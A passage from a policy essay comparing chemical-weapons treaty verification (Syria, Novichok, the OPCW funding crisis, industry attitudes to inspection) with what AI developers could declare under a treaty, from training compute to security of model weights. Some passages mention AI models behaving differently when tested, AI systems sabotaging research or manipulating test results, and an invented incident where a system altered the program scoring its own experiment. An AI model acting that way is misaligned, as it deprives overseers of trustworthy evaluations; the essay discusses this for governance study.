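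Governments also have less confrontational options, as in Sudan. Several have alleged that combatants used chemical weapons in its civil war, and have exchanged letters with Sudan under the treaty's rules for clarifying doubts. Britain has asked Sudan to investigate the allegations itself, and for now the government under suspicion is in charge of the investigation. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that his staff had no authority to act on their own, according to the OPCW.

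Every year without a request for a challenge inspection probably makes the first request harder, because it would look like an extraordinary step. The threat of an inspection may still have some deterrent value, since a government planning a secret plant has to allow for one, but nobody can measure how much. The Technical Secretariat trains for these inspections but has never carried one out.

### Syria's false declarations

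Syria joined the treaty in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Its government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The declaration covered weapons rather than industry, but it followed the same kind of route, from a national government to the Technical Secretariat to the other members.

The Technical Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which started raising inconsistencies in Syria's declaration in 2014. In response to the team's questions, Syria amended its original declaration 20 times. The amendments added a weapons production plant, four research sites, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a large quantity of munitions. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The OPCW repeatedly told its members that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

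In November 2018 the inspectors' samples from a military research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, contained traces of a chemical from the Schedule 2 group that includes Calder's flame retardant. The inspectors could not explain the traces and were still asking about them six years later, but Syrian officials gave them no new technical information. Other governments therefore knew that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but not what was missing or where it was.

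Other governments found out how many sites Syria may have left undeclared only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, an account of a Security Council meeting, reports that more than 100 sites beyond the declared 26 may have had some role in the programme.

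The search was difficult even with Syria's cooperation. In August 2025, experts from Assad's programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit until the area was safe, and the Technical Secretariat asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed in a local scrapyard. The inspectors went there and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation. The cylinders may have been removed through carelessness rather than to conceal them, but the inspectors lost the evidence either way.

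The larger find came in May 2026, when Syrian teams located ingredients for sarin, 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, the weapons being similar to those Assad's forces had used in attacks in 2013 and 2017 (Karabacak, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). The searches, at three locations, also turned up mixing equipment and hexamine, which Assad's forces used to stabilise sarin (The National, *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*, 2026). The authorities detained 18 people, several of them former major generals. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited some of the undeclared sites and that the OPCW confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions.

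Not every government accepted the conclusions. UN News' *Syria* reports that in the Security Council the following month, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the find a "momentous discovery", Britain's delegate treated it as further proof that Assad had deceived the world, and Russia's questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. In August Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW verification, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

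Syria shows that a determined government can lie to the OPCW for more than a decade. Syria's hidden bombs were found only after a change of government. The checks did force 20 corrections, though, and they gave other governments a documented reason for distrust, which helped lead the members to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021.

### Russia and the Novichok attacks

The OPCW verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain says Russian operatives carried out the attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also accuses Russia of poisoning Navalny with a related agent in 2020 and of "highly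 likely" killing him with epibatidine, a toxin, in 2024. Russia denies the accusations.

If Britain is right, a state kept making or storing these agents while its factories were open to inspection. The inspections would have had little chance of detecting this, because an assassin needs only a tiny quantity, which a government laboratory can make without ordering anything unusual from a chemical company. A mass balance at a large plant could not reveal the loss of a few grams.

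Epibatidine would be even harder to detect through industry declarations. It comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it synthetically since the 1990s. They hoped to develop it into a painkiller but gave up because the effective dose is too close to the lethal one. The toxin has no commercial market, so there are no producers or customers whose declarations could be compared. The Director-General told members that the treaty still bans using it to kill.

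Declarations are also a poor guide to how a government will use something it holds lawfully. By the end of 2024, 137 members had declared riot control agents, mostly tear gas, which police may use at home but soldiers may not use as a weapon. Tests on samples from the battlefield in Ukraine have found CS, a tear gas. An accurate declaration of a CS stock would give no warning of its use in battle. Even when laboratories identify a chemical, the Technical Secretariat has no standing authority outside Syria to decide who used it. Britain now wants the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, which would require the members' agreement.

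### Is this a fair test of industrial inspections?

Supporters of the industrial checks can reply that Syria and Russia are the wrong test. Article VI covers lawful chemical work, and its inspections are meant to make it harder to divert chemicals from industry. If a government hides bombs on an air base, or a few grams of poison in a state laboratory, an inspector at Calder has not missed a diversion. Britain's statement describes verification as a way of "building confidence between States Parties", a more modest aim than finding every weapon.

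The reply is right about the purpose, but it also limits how much clean industrial inspections can reassure a foreign government. Suppose 100 countries look equally suspicious and ten have secret weapons programmes, nine on military sites and one inside declared chemical plants. Perfect inspections of declared plants would expose only that one. Nine of the remaining 99 countries would still have programmes, so the chance that any one of them was cheating would fall only from 10 to about 9 per cent.

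This calculation leaves out deterrence. Without the inspections, more of the ten governments might use their chemical plants to make weapons. Nobody can tell how many more, because nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start.

Industry was relevant in Syria's case too. Hexamine has many ordinary uses, such as in resins and camping fuel, and is on none of the treaty's lists, so a supplier could have sold it to Syria without either government having to declare the trade. Even a military programme may rely on commercial supplies, and the declarations cover only some of these. Britain wants the members to substantially reform the verification system at their next review conference, in 2028. It argued in a November 2026 statement that returning to the old number of inspections will not be enough.

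### What happens when a member does not pay

All of this depends on money from the members. Each year the OPCW divides its budget among them and asks them to pay within 30 days. In 2025 some paid so late that the OPCW had to take €3 million from its reserve. In 2026 the shortfall was much larger.

Sabrina Dallafior, who became Director-General of the OPCW in July 2026, told the members' annual conference on 23 November that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid. *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026) cites an estimate by Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, that Washington had paid only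 20 per cent of its €17 million share by October. That would leave €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve.

TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported that Dallafior had asked every division of the Technical Secretariat to pause its operational activities from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027. She warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the overdue money did not arrive very soon, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The pause also covered work in Syria that depended partly on donations. In October, Koblentz had already warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

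None of these reports gives the number of industrial inspections that the pause cancelled. An instruction to every division would include the inspectors, so probably few or no inspections took place in December. The OPCW had planned 210 for the year, or 17 to 18 a month. At an even pace, a month without inspections would cut the total to about 192, fewer than in 2024 or 2025. The loss would be smaller if the inspectors had finished most of the year's visits by November, and larger if they were behind schedule, as the previous Director-General had feared in March.

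The revised 2027 budget, which the Executive Council supported unanimously, provides for a return to 241 industrial inspections. If operations stayed suspended in the new year, each month of suspension would mean about 20 fewer inspections. Governments would still have to submit their declarations by 31 March. The Technical Secretariat could still compare trade figures and ask questions by letter, but other members would have to rely on the declaring government's account of what was happening inside its plants.

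## Why chemical companies accepted inspection and drug companies resisted it

Inspectors can enter Calder Organics because the chemical industry agreed, before the CWC existed, to let foreigners inspect its plants. There was little precedent for this. Nuclear safeguards covered a fairly small number of civilian sites, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave Soviet teams access to two American factories, both run by defence contractors. The CWC reached thousands of firms with no connection to weapons, and the main American chemical association backed it. When governments tried to set up similar inspections for biology in the 1990s, drug companies opposed them, and the plan collapsed in 2001.

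### From making gas to backing a ban

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War. It then successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1993), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*, traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when companies learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange that military work could ruin their reputations.

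The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) represented about 180 companies that owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical capacity. It began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, the CMA had three reasons. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to help write the treaty than to have a bad one forced on them. Opposing a ban on poison gas would also have looked terrible. In October 1987 the CMA's board made support its formal policy. Executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the negotiations.

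In September 1989 the Australian government invited diplomats and companies to a conference in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies attending accounted for about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production. In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*, Prime Minister Hawke (1989) told them that honest traders would live under suspicion without a treaty, while credible checks would let them sell freely for any civilian purpose.

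The industry delegates pledged to help governments achieve a chemical weapons ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that the big producers had been divided over inspections, and that the last to agree were developing countries worried about their economic growth. Iran and Iraq, each accused of gassing the other's troops, were also parties to the pledge. The broad pledge was easy to sign because it did not settle how inspections would work. The more useful result was a standing industry forum that met the negotiators in Geneva.

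### Rehearsals in working plants

Governments also tested the draft rules in national trial inspections, which were practice inspections of their own civilian and military sites. Ross, Sams and Wright analysed more than 40 of them in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (1991), a report for the American arms control agency.

In February 1989, American officials spent three days on a trial inspection at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, owned by the chemical company Akzo. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) describes two aims for such exercises: to learn how to tell whether a plant was making chemicals for weapons, and to get companies used to being inspected. In another trial, government experts played the part of an international inspectorate to test whether they could check the quantity and use of civilian chemicals while respecting a company's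 interest in keeping its data confidential. That trial is recorded in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the CWC.

East Germany rehearsed a more hostile situation, a challenge inspection, and described it in its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990). Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, links the report to a step-by-step method in which inspectors begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results leave them in doubt. The United States tested this method in two trials. Britain instead let inspectors at four military sites choose at random which parts to see, and concluded that they could check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets.

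Several of these ideas reappear in the treaty, though it is hard to separate the effect of the trials from that of ordinary bargaining.

| Idea before the treaty | What the treaty has now |
|---|---|
| Britain's random choice of areas, tested at military sites | A host may ask challenge inspectors to pick a sample of buildings at random |
| A 1991 draft category for information that must never leave the plant | Site plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant |
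| Facility agreements for each site, which companies wanted and Sweden thought too expensive | The rule for Schedule 2 sites unless both sides waive it, and optional for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs |
| A separate annex on confidentiality, which France proposed in 1989 | The Confidentiality Annex |

The annex was still fragmentary in late 1991, when Greco complained that it hardly mentioned the duties of National Authorities. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which was close to the final treaty, included it as a separate section.

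The trials were seriously limited because, as Ross and colleagues note, only citizens of the host country took part. A trial could therefore show whether a procedure was practical but not whether a foreign inspector would steal anything. Soviet delegations did visit an Akzo plant and a DuPont plant in the United States around 1990, under a separate agreement between the two governments, but two visits were too few to settle the question.

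Both sides in the American debate later cited the trials. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, told senators that companies had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Opponents used the government's own trials to argue that companies would lose confidential information.

### What companies stood to gain

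Reputation helps to explain the timing of the Canberra pledge. Nine months earlier, according to the Sussex-Harvard rolling CBW chronology's *News Chronology December 1988 through March 1989*, the press had reported an apparent leak from the US State Department alleging that West German drug companies had supplied hundreds of tons of ingredients for a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. Any company might want to distance itself from that. But a company can condemn poison gas without letting inspectors in, so concern for reputation explains support for a ban better than it explains consent to inspections.

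Companies asked for more inspections than governments had planned, which is stronger evidence that they cared about equal rules. Early drafts concentrated on plants that made listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under such rules, inspectors could have visited Calder's flame-retardant building but not a foreign plant with similar reactors that made only solvents. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Negotiators widened the rules considerably but did not go that far. The American government worried about sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

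States may resist inspection when it would expose them more than others. Greco recounts that in negotiations on conventional forces in Europe, France and Britain refused to let inspectors monitor arms factories, partly because the treaty would not have covered factories in the United States, Canada or the Soviet Union east of the Urals. Chemical companies probably had motives besides fairness, since adding thousands of plants to the list also made a visit to any one of them less likely.

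Trade gave American companies a reason to want the United States to join the CWC quickly. If it had stayed outside, members would eventually have had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with it. In a letter quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned of losing "hundreds of millions" in overseas sales, and Clinton (1997) made the same argument in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so a loss of $600 million would have been 1 per cent of the total, though it would have hurt particular firms much more. But the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, long before it faced this penalty, so trade cannot explain its original decision.

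Companies also hoped the treaty would loosen American export controls. Dow Chemical complained that these controls made it harder to supply its own foreign subsidiaries. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Unverifiable, Unenforceable, and A Burden To Business*, described this motive more critically, pointing to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. The Office of Technology Assessment also considered looser controls a strong incentive, but expected the restrictions to last at least another decade.

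Companies influenced the convention's text. Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's group of executives, said they had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality". He had an interest in claiming credit, but the American law of 1998 supports his account. It provided an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a way to seek compensation for lost secrets, both of which the industry was asking for in 1993. The European chemical federation failed to limit random inspections to looking for Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors also check whether a site's declaration is accurate. Companies were not the only ones demanding confidentiality, since military secrets caused American negotiators more trouble than trade secrets did.

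### The companies that objected

The CMA spoke for most of the industry's capacity, but the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, and many other firms bought and processed chemicals. The National Center for Public Policy Research claimed in *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that as many as 8,000 companies might have to file reports and that most did not know what the treaty would mean for them. The official estimates cited in the law firm's advisory total only about 4,100. But the critics had a point about awareness, since the Office of Technology Assessment had warned that small firms would be hard to identify and notify. It had also warned that the paperwork would burden small firms more than large ones.

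FindLaw lists four worries among American companies: losing trade secrets, legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. Some owners took their views to Congress. Wayne Spears, who owned a manufacturing firm in California, was a witness at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on 15 April 1997, as was Webber. Opponents claimed the support of the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, but the federation denied this and said it did not expect the treaty to affect its members.

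The objections led to some changes. That spring, Clinton announced an agreement to require a warrant for any involuntary search of an American business under the treaty, and the Senate approved ratification on 24 April. Large companies have continued to support the treaty. In 2018, after two decades of inspections, René van Sloten reaffirmed the support of the international chemical industry council, whose members account for over 90 per cent of global chemical sales (*Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, 2018). Small firms have no equivalent body to report whether they also support it.

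### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. By early 2001 they had a nearly complete text. Under it, governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production sites, such as vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations on request.

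The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main drug industry association, opposed the random visits but was willing to accept investigations where there was a specific suspicion. Its members feared that visits would expose their microbial strains and production methods. They also feared for their reputations, because a visit from weapons inspectors might alarm patients and investors even if it found nothing. And they doubted that a visit could prove anything, since the same fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

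The protocol's confidentiality rules were at least as strict as the CWC's. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft as it stood in early 2000. Most of its rules followed the CWC's, but its secrecy agreements would have bound staff for life instead of for five years after they left. Negotiators were still considering whether the organisation could lose its legal immunity after a leak, a possibility the CWC rules out. A provision less reassuring to companies would have required governments to exchange their full declarations with each other, including parts marked confidential, and to protect what they received.

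On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the protocol. One of his reasons was to protect business secrets. The Bush administration also believed that the protocol would neither catch nor deter cheats, would undermine export controls, and would allow visits that could expose weak points in American defences against biological attack. Britain and other European countries with large drug industries were prepared to go ahead, so opposition from drug companies was not enough on its own to make a government refuse.

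### Are biological secrets different?

One explanation for the drug companies' resistance is that they had more to lose from inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a new drug took an average of $194 million and 12 years to develop, compared with $25 million and 10 years for a new pesticide. The gap in cost may be exaggerated, because the drug figure includes the cost of tying up money for years and the pesticide figure may not. Basic methods for making most bulk chemicals are also already published, while a drug company may have years of unpublished research on its premises.

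Yet the same drug association had asked the Senate to approve the CWC, according to the Congressional Record. Many medicines are organic chemicals, so the CWC opened drug plants to foreign inspectors too. Having valuable secrets was therefore not enough by itself to make drug companies refuse inspection.

Biological secrets are also easier to carry away. A few cells on a swab could be enough to grow a company's production strain, just as a copy of a model's weights gives a thief the model itself. A drop of Calder's solvent would reveal the additive but not how to make it cheaply. Precautions such as changing clothes and leaving equipment behind would reduce the risk, and visitors may not be the main danger. In a 1992 survey, 11 American chemical companies reported 21 attempts to take their secrets, and current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of them. The sample is tiny, but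 an employee with a freezer key has far more opportunity to steal than an inspector under escort.

Biology gives inspectors less to check than chemistry does. A chemical company cannot make tonnes of a chemical without buying tonnes of ingredients, so its records of purchases and production should be consistent. A laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a small vial in days, and then sterilise the tank. An inspection would therefore put a drug company's secrets at risk but could do little to reassure anyone. The industry and the American government agreed on this point, which seems to explain the companies' resistance better than the commercial value of their secrets does.

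### Which conditions seem to have mattered

The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. Chemical companies most likely consented because inspections also applied to their competitors, because they had years to shape and try out the procedures, and because inspectors could learn something useful without seeing everything. The companies joined the talks out of concern for their reputation, and they pressed for ratification because of the threat to trade.

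The drug companies had less reason to compromise. The protocol carried no trade penalty comparable to the ban on Schedule 2 sales, so staying out would have cost American firms little. Their introduction to inspection had also been much more adversarial than a rehearsal with officials from their own government. In 1994, Russian experts visited Pfizer sites in the United States under an agreement intended to settle suspicions about secret biological weapons work.

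The government's position also mattered. Clinton wanted the CWC and could offer companies warrants and legal protection in return for their support. In 2001 the Bush administration had its own objections to the protocol, which better terms for drug companies would not have resolved.

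## What an AI company could declare

A chemical company can report how many tonnes it made and sold without revealing its recipe, and other governments still learn something from the figures. No single figure works as well for an AI developer, but a developer holds at least six kinds of information that a rival government might want. The table lists each with its nearest counterpart in the CWC.

| Candidate | Nearest CWC counterpart | Unit | What a foreign government would learn | What a competitor would learn |
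|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Amount of a Schedule 2 chemical made, and the plan for next year | FLOP, with dates | The scale of the next model and roughly when it will be ready | How much computing the developer needed for its results, and its release schedule |
| Computing clusters | Production capacity of a plant | FLOP per second | The largest run the developer could attempt | Its room to grow |
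| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Blinded analysis of a sample | Above or below a set level, though none is agreed | Whether the model can do what the government fears | Little from a bare result, much from detailed scores |
| Serious incidents | An inspection finding, such as an issue requiring further attention | Number and severity | Whether the developer controls its systems | Weak points in its products |
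| Use of AI in its own AI research | Use on site of a plant's own product | Share of research computing | Whether progress may be about to speed up | How the developer organises its research |
| Security of model weights | Mass balance, which shows whether anything has gone missing | Strongest attacker the defences could stop, though no scale is agreed | Whether someone else could steal the model | Little, unless it wants to steal them |

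### The six candidates

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. A developer could declare the run's size in FLOP, much as a plant declares a Schedule 2 tonnage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices that could certify how a data centre uses its chips, also lists the amount of training data and the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. Declaring all three figures would harm the company more than declaring FLOP alone, because a competitor could see how it divides its computing between a larger model and more data, which is part of its training method. A foreign government would gain much less from the extra figures.

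A company could declare its clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together, and their speed in FLOP per second, which resembles a plant's declared capacity. Regulatory proposals often set the threshold at 10^20 FLOP per second, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Developers would lose the least by declaring clusters, because large ones are hard to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite images, infrared images of the heat from the chips, and electricity use among the ways a government could find one without anyone's permission. A stronger objection than lost secrecy is that an official list of addresses would also help a government planning sabotage or an air strike.

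Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These results come closest to what a foreign government wants to know, but they are hard to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and considers how commercially sensitive each would be. It rates scores on tests of research skill as low in sensitivity, because companies like to publish good ones, but warns that companies may leave out weak ones. Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model, and a test stops being informative once models score as high as it can measure. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had already reached that point on all the company's cyberattack tests. Unlike chemical samples, models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and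 behave differently.

Serious AI incidents have no real counterpart in the CWC. The treaty's industry forms have no entry for thefts or accidents, so the nearest match is what inspectors record when they find a problem. Chan and colleagues suggest recording attempts by AI systems to subvert a developer's research, such as sabotaging experiments or manipulating test results. For each attempt, the developer would record when and how it was discovered, the actual or potential damage, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. They rate this information as moderately to highly sensitive. The totals would also be easy to misread. A developer with good monitoring would find more incidents than a careless one, so a government that ranked developers by incident count would favor those with poor monitoring.

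The use of AI in AI research matters because a developer whose systems improve their own successors could pull ahead quickly. Outsiders know little about it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI developer Anthropic, similarly argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. A company's own account may not be enough either. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research. It concluded that the company's survey of how people used the model was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

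A company could declare its spending and computing use, which are easier to count than opinions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on how developers divide their computing among research activities and what share of their AI research spending goes to computing. They would consider publishing only industry-wide totals, which resemble the CWC's aggregate national data and have the same weakness. If a country has two frontier developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

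The security of model weights is the most awkward item to declare. A government might reasonably worry that a terrorist group or a third country could steal a rival's model, so a developer could report the strongest attacker its defences could stop, from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service. But the government receiving the report may itself be the attacker most able to steal the model. Reporting weak security would encourage it to try, and a false claim of strong security would be hard to disprove.

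### A declaration by an invented developer

Larkmoor AI is an invented developer with one data centre. It owns 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. In 2026 it trained one large model for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Over that time the chips averaged 35 per cent of their top speed, because they often had to wait for data from memory or from each other. The size of the run was:

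100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

If the CWC's methods applied to AI, Larkmoor's government might file something like this.

| Entry | Declared for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkmoor AI, with the address of its data centre |
| Capacity | 100,000 accelerators; 10^20 FLOP per second in total |
| Large training runs | One, from 1 March to 29 May, of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Purpose | General-purpose language model for sale to businesses and the public |
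| Other computing | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and smaller runs; 4.0 × 10^26 on serving customers; 1.0 × 10^26 on AI systems doing Larkmoor's own research |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biological weapons: below the agreed level. Cyberattacks: above it |
| Serious incidents | One. On 12 August an AI system altered the program that scored its own experiment. Monitoring software caught it the same day |
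| Security of weights | Could stop organised criminals but not a foreign intelligence service |
| Plan for 2027 | One run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, starting in September |

The four computing figures add up to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about what the cluster would deliver in a year at 35 per cent of its top speed. This is a little like a mass balance, because the computing for a second large run would have to come out of one of the other entries. But the total depends heavily on the 35 per cent figure. Outsiders might estimate the number of chips from the size of the building and its electricity supply, but they would have to trust the declared average speed until someone found a way to check it. If Larkmoor claimed 12 per cent instead, the declared size of its run would fall to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^26.

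Larkmoor used 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP on research of all kinds, and about 14 per cent of that went to running AI systems that did the research. One year's share means little by itself, but if it rose to 50 per cent the next year, a foreign government would have good reason to ask questions.

An AI company's purpose entry would be less useful than Calder's was. When Calder declared that textile finishers had bought its flame retardant, it ruled out other uses for those tonnes. Declaring one use of a general-purpose model doesn't rule out others, because the same copy can serve a bank and an air force on the same day.

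The entries on cyberattacks and security are harmless separately but dangerous together, because a foreign intelligence service that read both would know that Larkmoor has a model skilled at breaking into networks and that the service could probably steal it. Under the CWC, other governments can ask for a list of Schedule 2 sites that leaves out the sensitive figures. An AI declaration would need to keep sensitive information at least that separate.

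### What counts as training

The 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP covers only the final run. Larkmoor also used 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and smaller runs, and its engineers must have learned how to set up the final run from some of them. Deciding whether to count this compute is like deciding what counts as production under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and counting all of it would more than double Larkmoor's figure.

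*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) accepts that companies should be allowed reasonable approximations. But it criticises guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out repeated computing and abandoned branches of training. It argues that these exclusions would let developers omit large parts of their work from official figures.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of text, and in post-training the developer improves its behaviour and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training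 as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them cut pre-training computing roughly tenfold for the same performance. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI compares spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training for an equally good model.

These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI says the exact figures are uncertain. If they are right, a foreign government that ranked models by declared FLOP would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of the better model. It might also have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, when the company's yearly spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, but a treaty's declaration form also has to work in exceptional years.

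Counting all the computing behind a model could count some of it twice in a national total. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model trained on text generated by a larger one should include the computing used to train the larger model. If it should, two developers in the same country who used the same large model would both declare that computing.

### A threshold that drifts

A tonne of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard gas today as it did in 1993, so the CWC's threshold for it still covers the same risk. But the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, as researchers find better training methods and data.

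Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year. After three years, developers would need 1/27 as much computing for the same result. A model as capable as Larkmoor's would take about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of a threshold fixed at 10^26. Larkmoor could train it in just over three days instead of 90, or a much smaller company could train it in 90 days with 3,700 chips. A developer who stayed just under the threshold could train a model that would take about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today, ten times as much as Larkmoor's run.

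| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years to match Larkmoor's model | Accelerators for a 90-day run at 35 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 2 times | 3.4 × 10^25 | 12,500 |
| 3 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 2.7 × 10^23 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | Less than one |

Nobody knows which row is right. A widely used estimate from 2024 is a gain of 2.83 times a year, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. The highest rates cannot last long, because after three years at 60 times a year a single chip would do the work of Larkmoor's whole cluster. Even the lower rates would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within a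 few years.

The gain may be smaller for runs small enough to fall under a threshold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes of method that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They found that it cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in one of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a developer that kept its runs small would miss part of the 27-fold gain.

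A treaty might change the pattern, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were working on large runs. If governments capped the size of runs, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

Developers can also get more from a model after training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. Running a model for longer on each question, so that it reasons at length or tries many answers, also improves results. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that with longer running, a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24, and finds that none of the existing legal thresholds covers this use of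 computing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of the techniques stop helping after a while. It suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from longer running. A declaration based on training alone would not distinguish a model that answers at once from the same model using far more computing on each answer.

### Thresholds as a way to choose whom to ask

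Defenders of compute thresholds usually say they aren't meant to measure danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. It recommends using thresholds only as an initial filter to bring a model to a regulator's attention, and then using other evidence to decide what the developer must do. The CWC's thresholds work in much the same way, which is why Calder was put on the inspection list for a harmless solvent.

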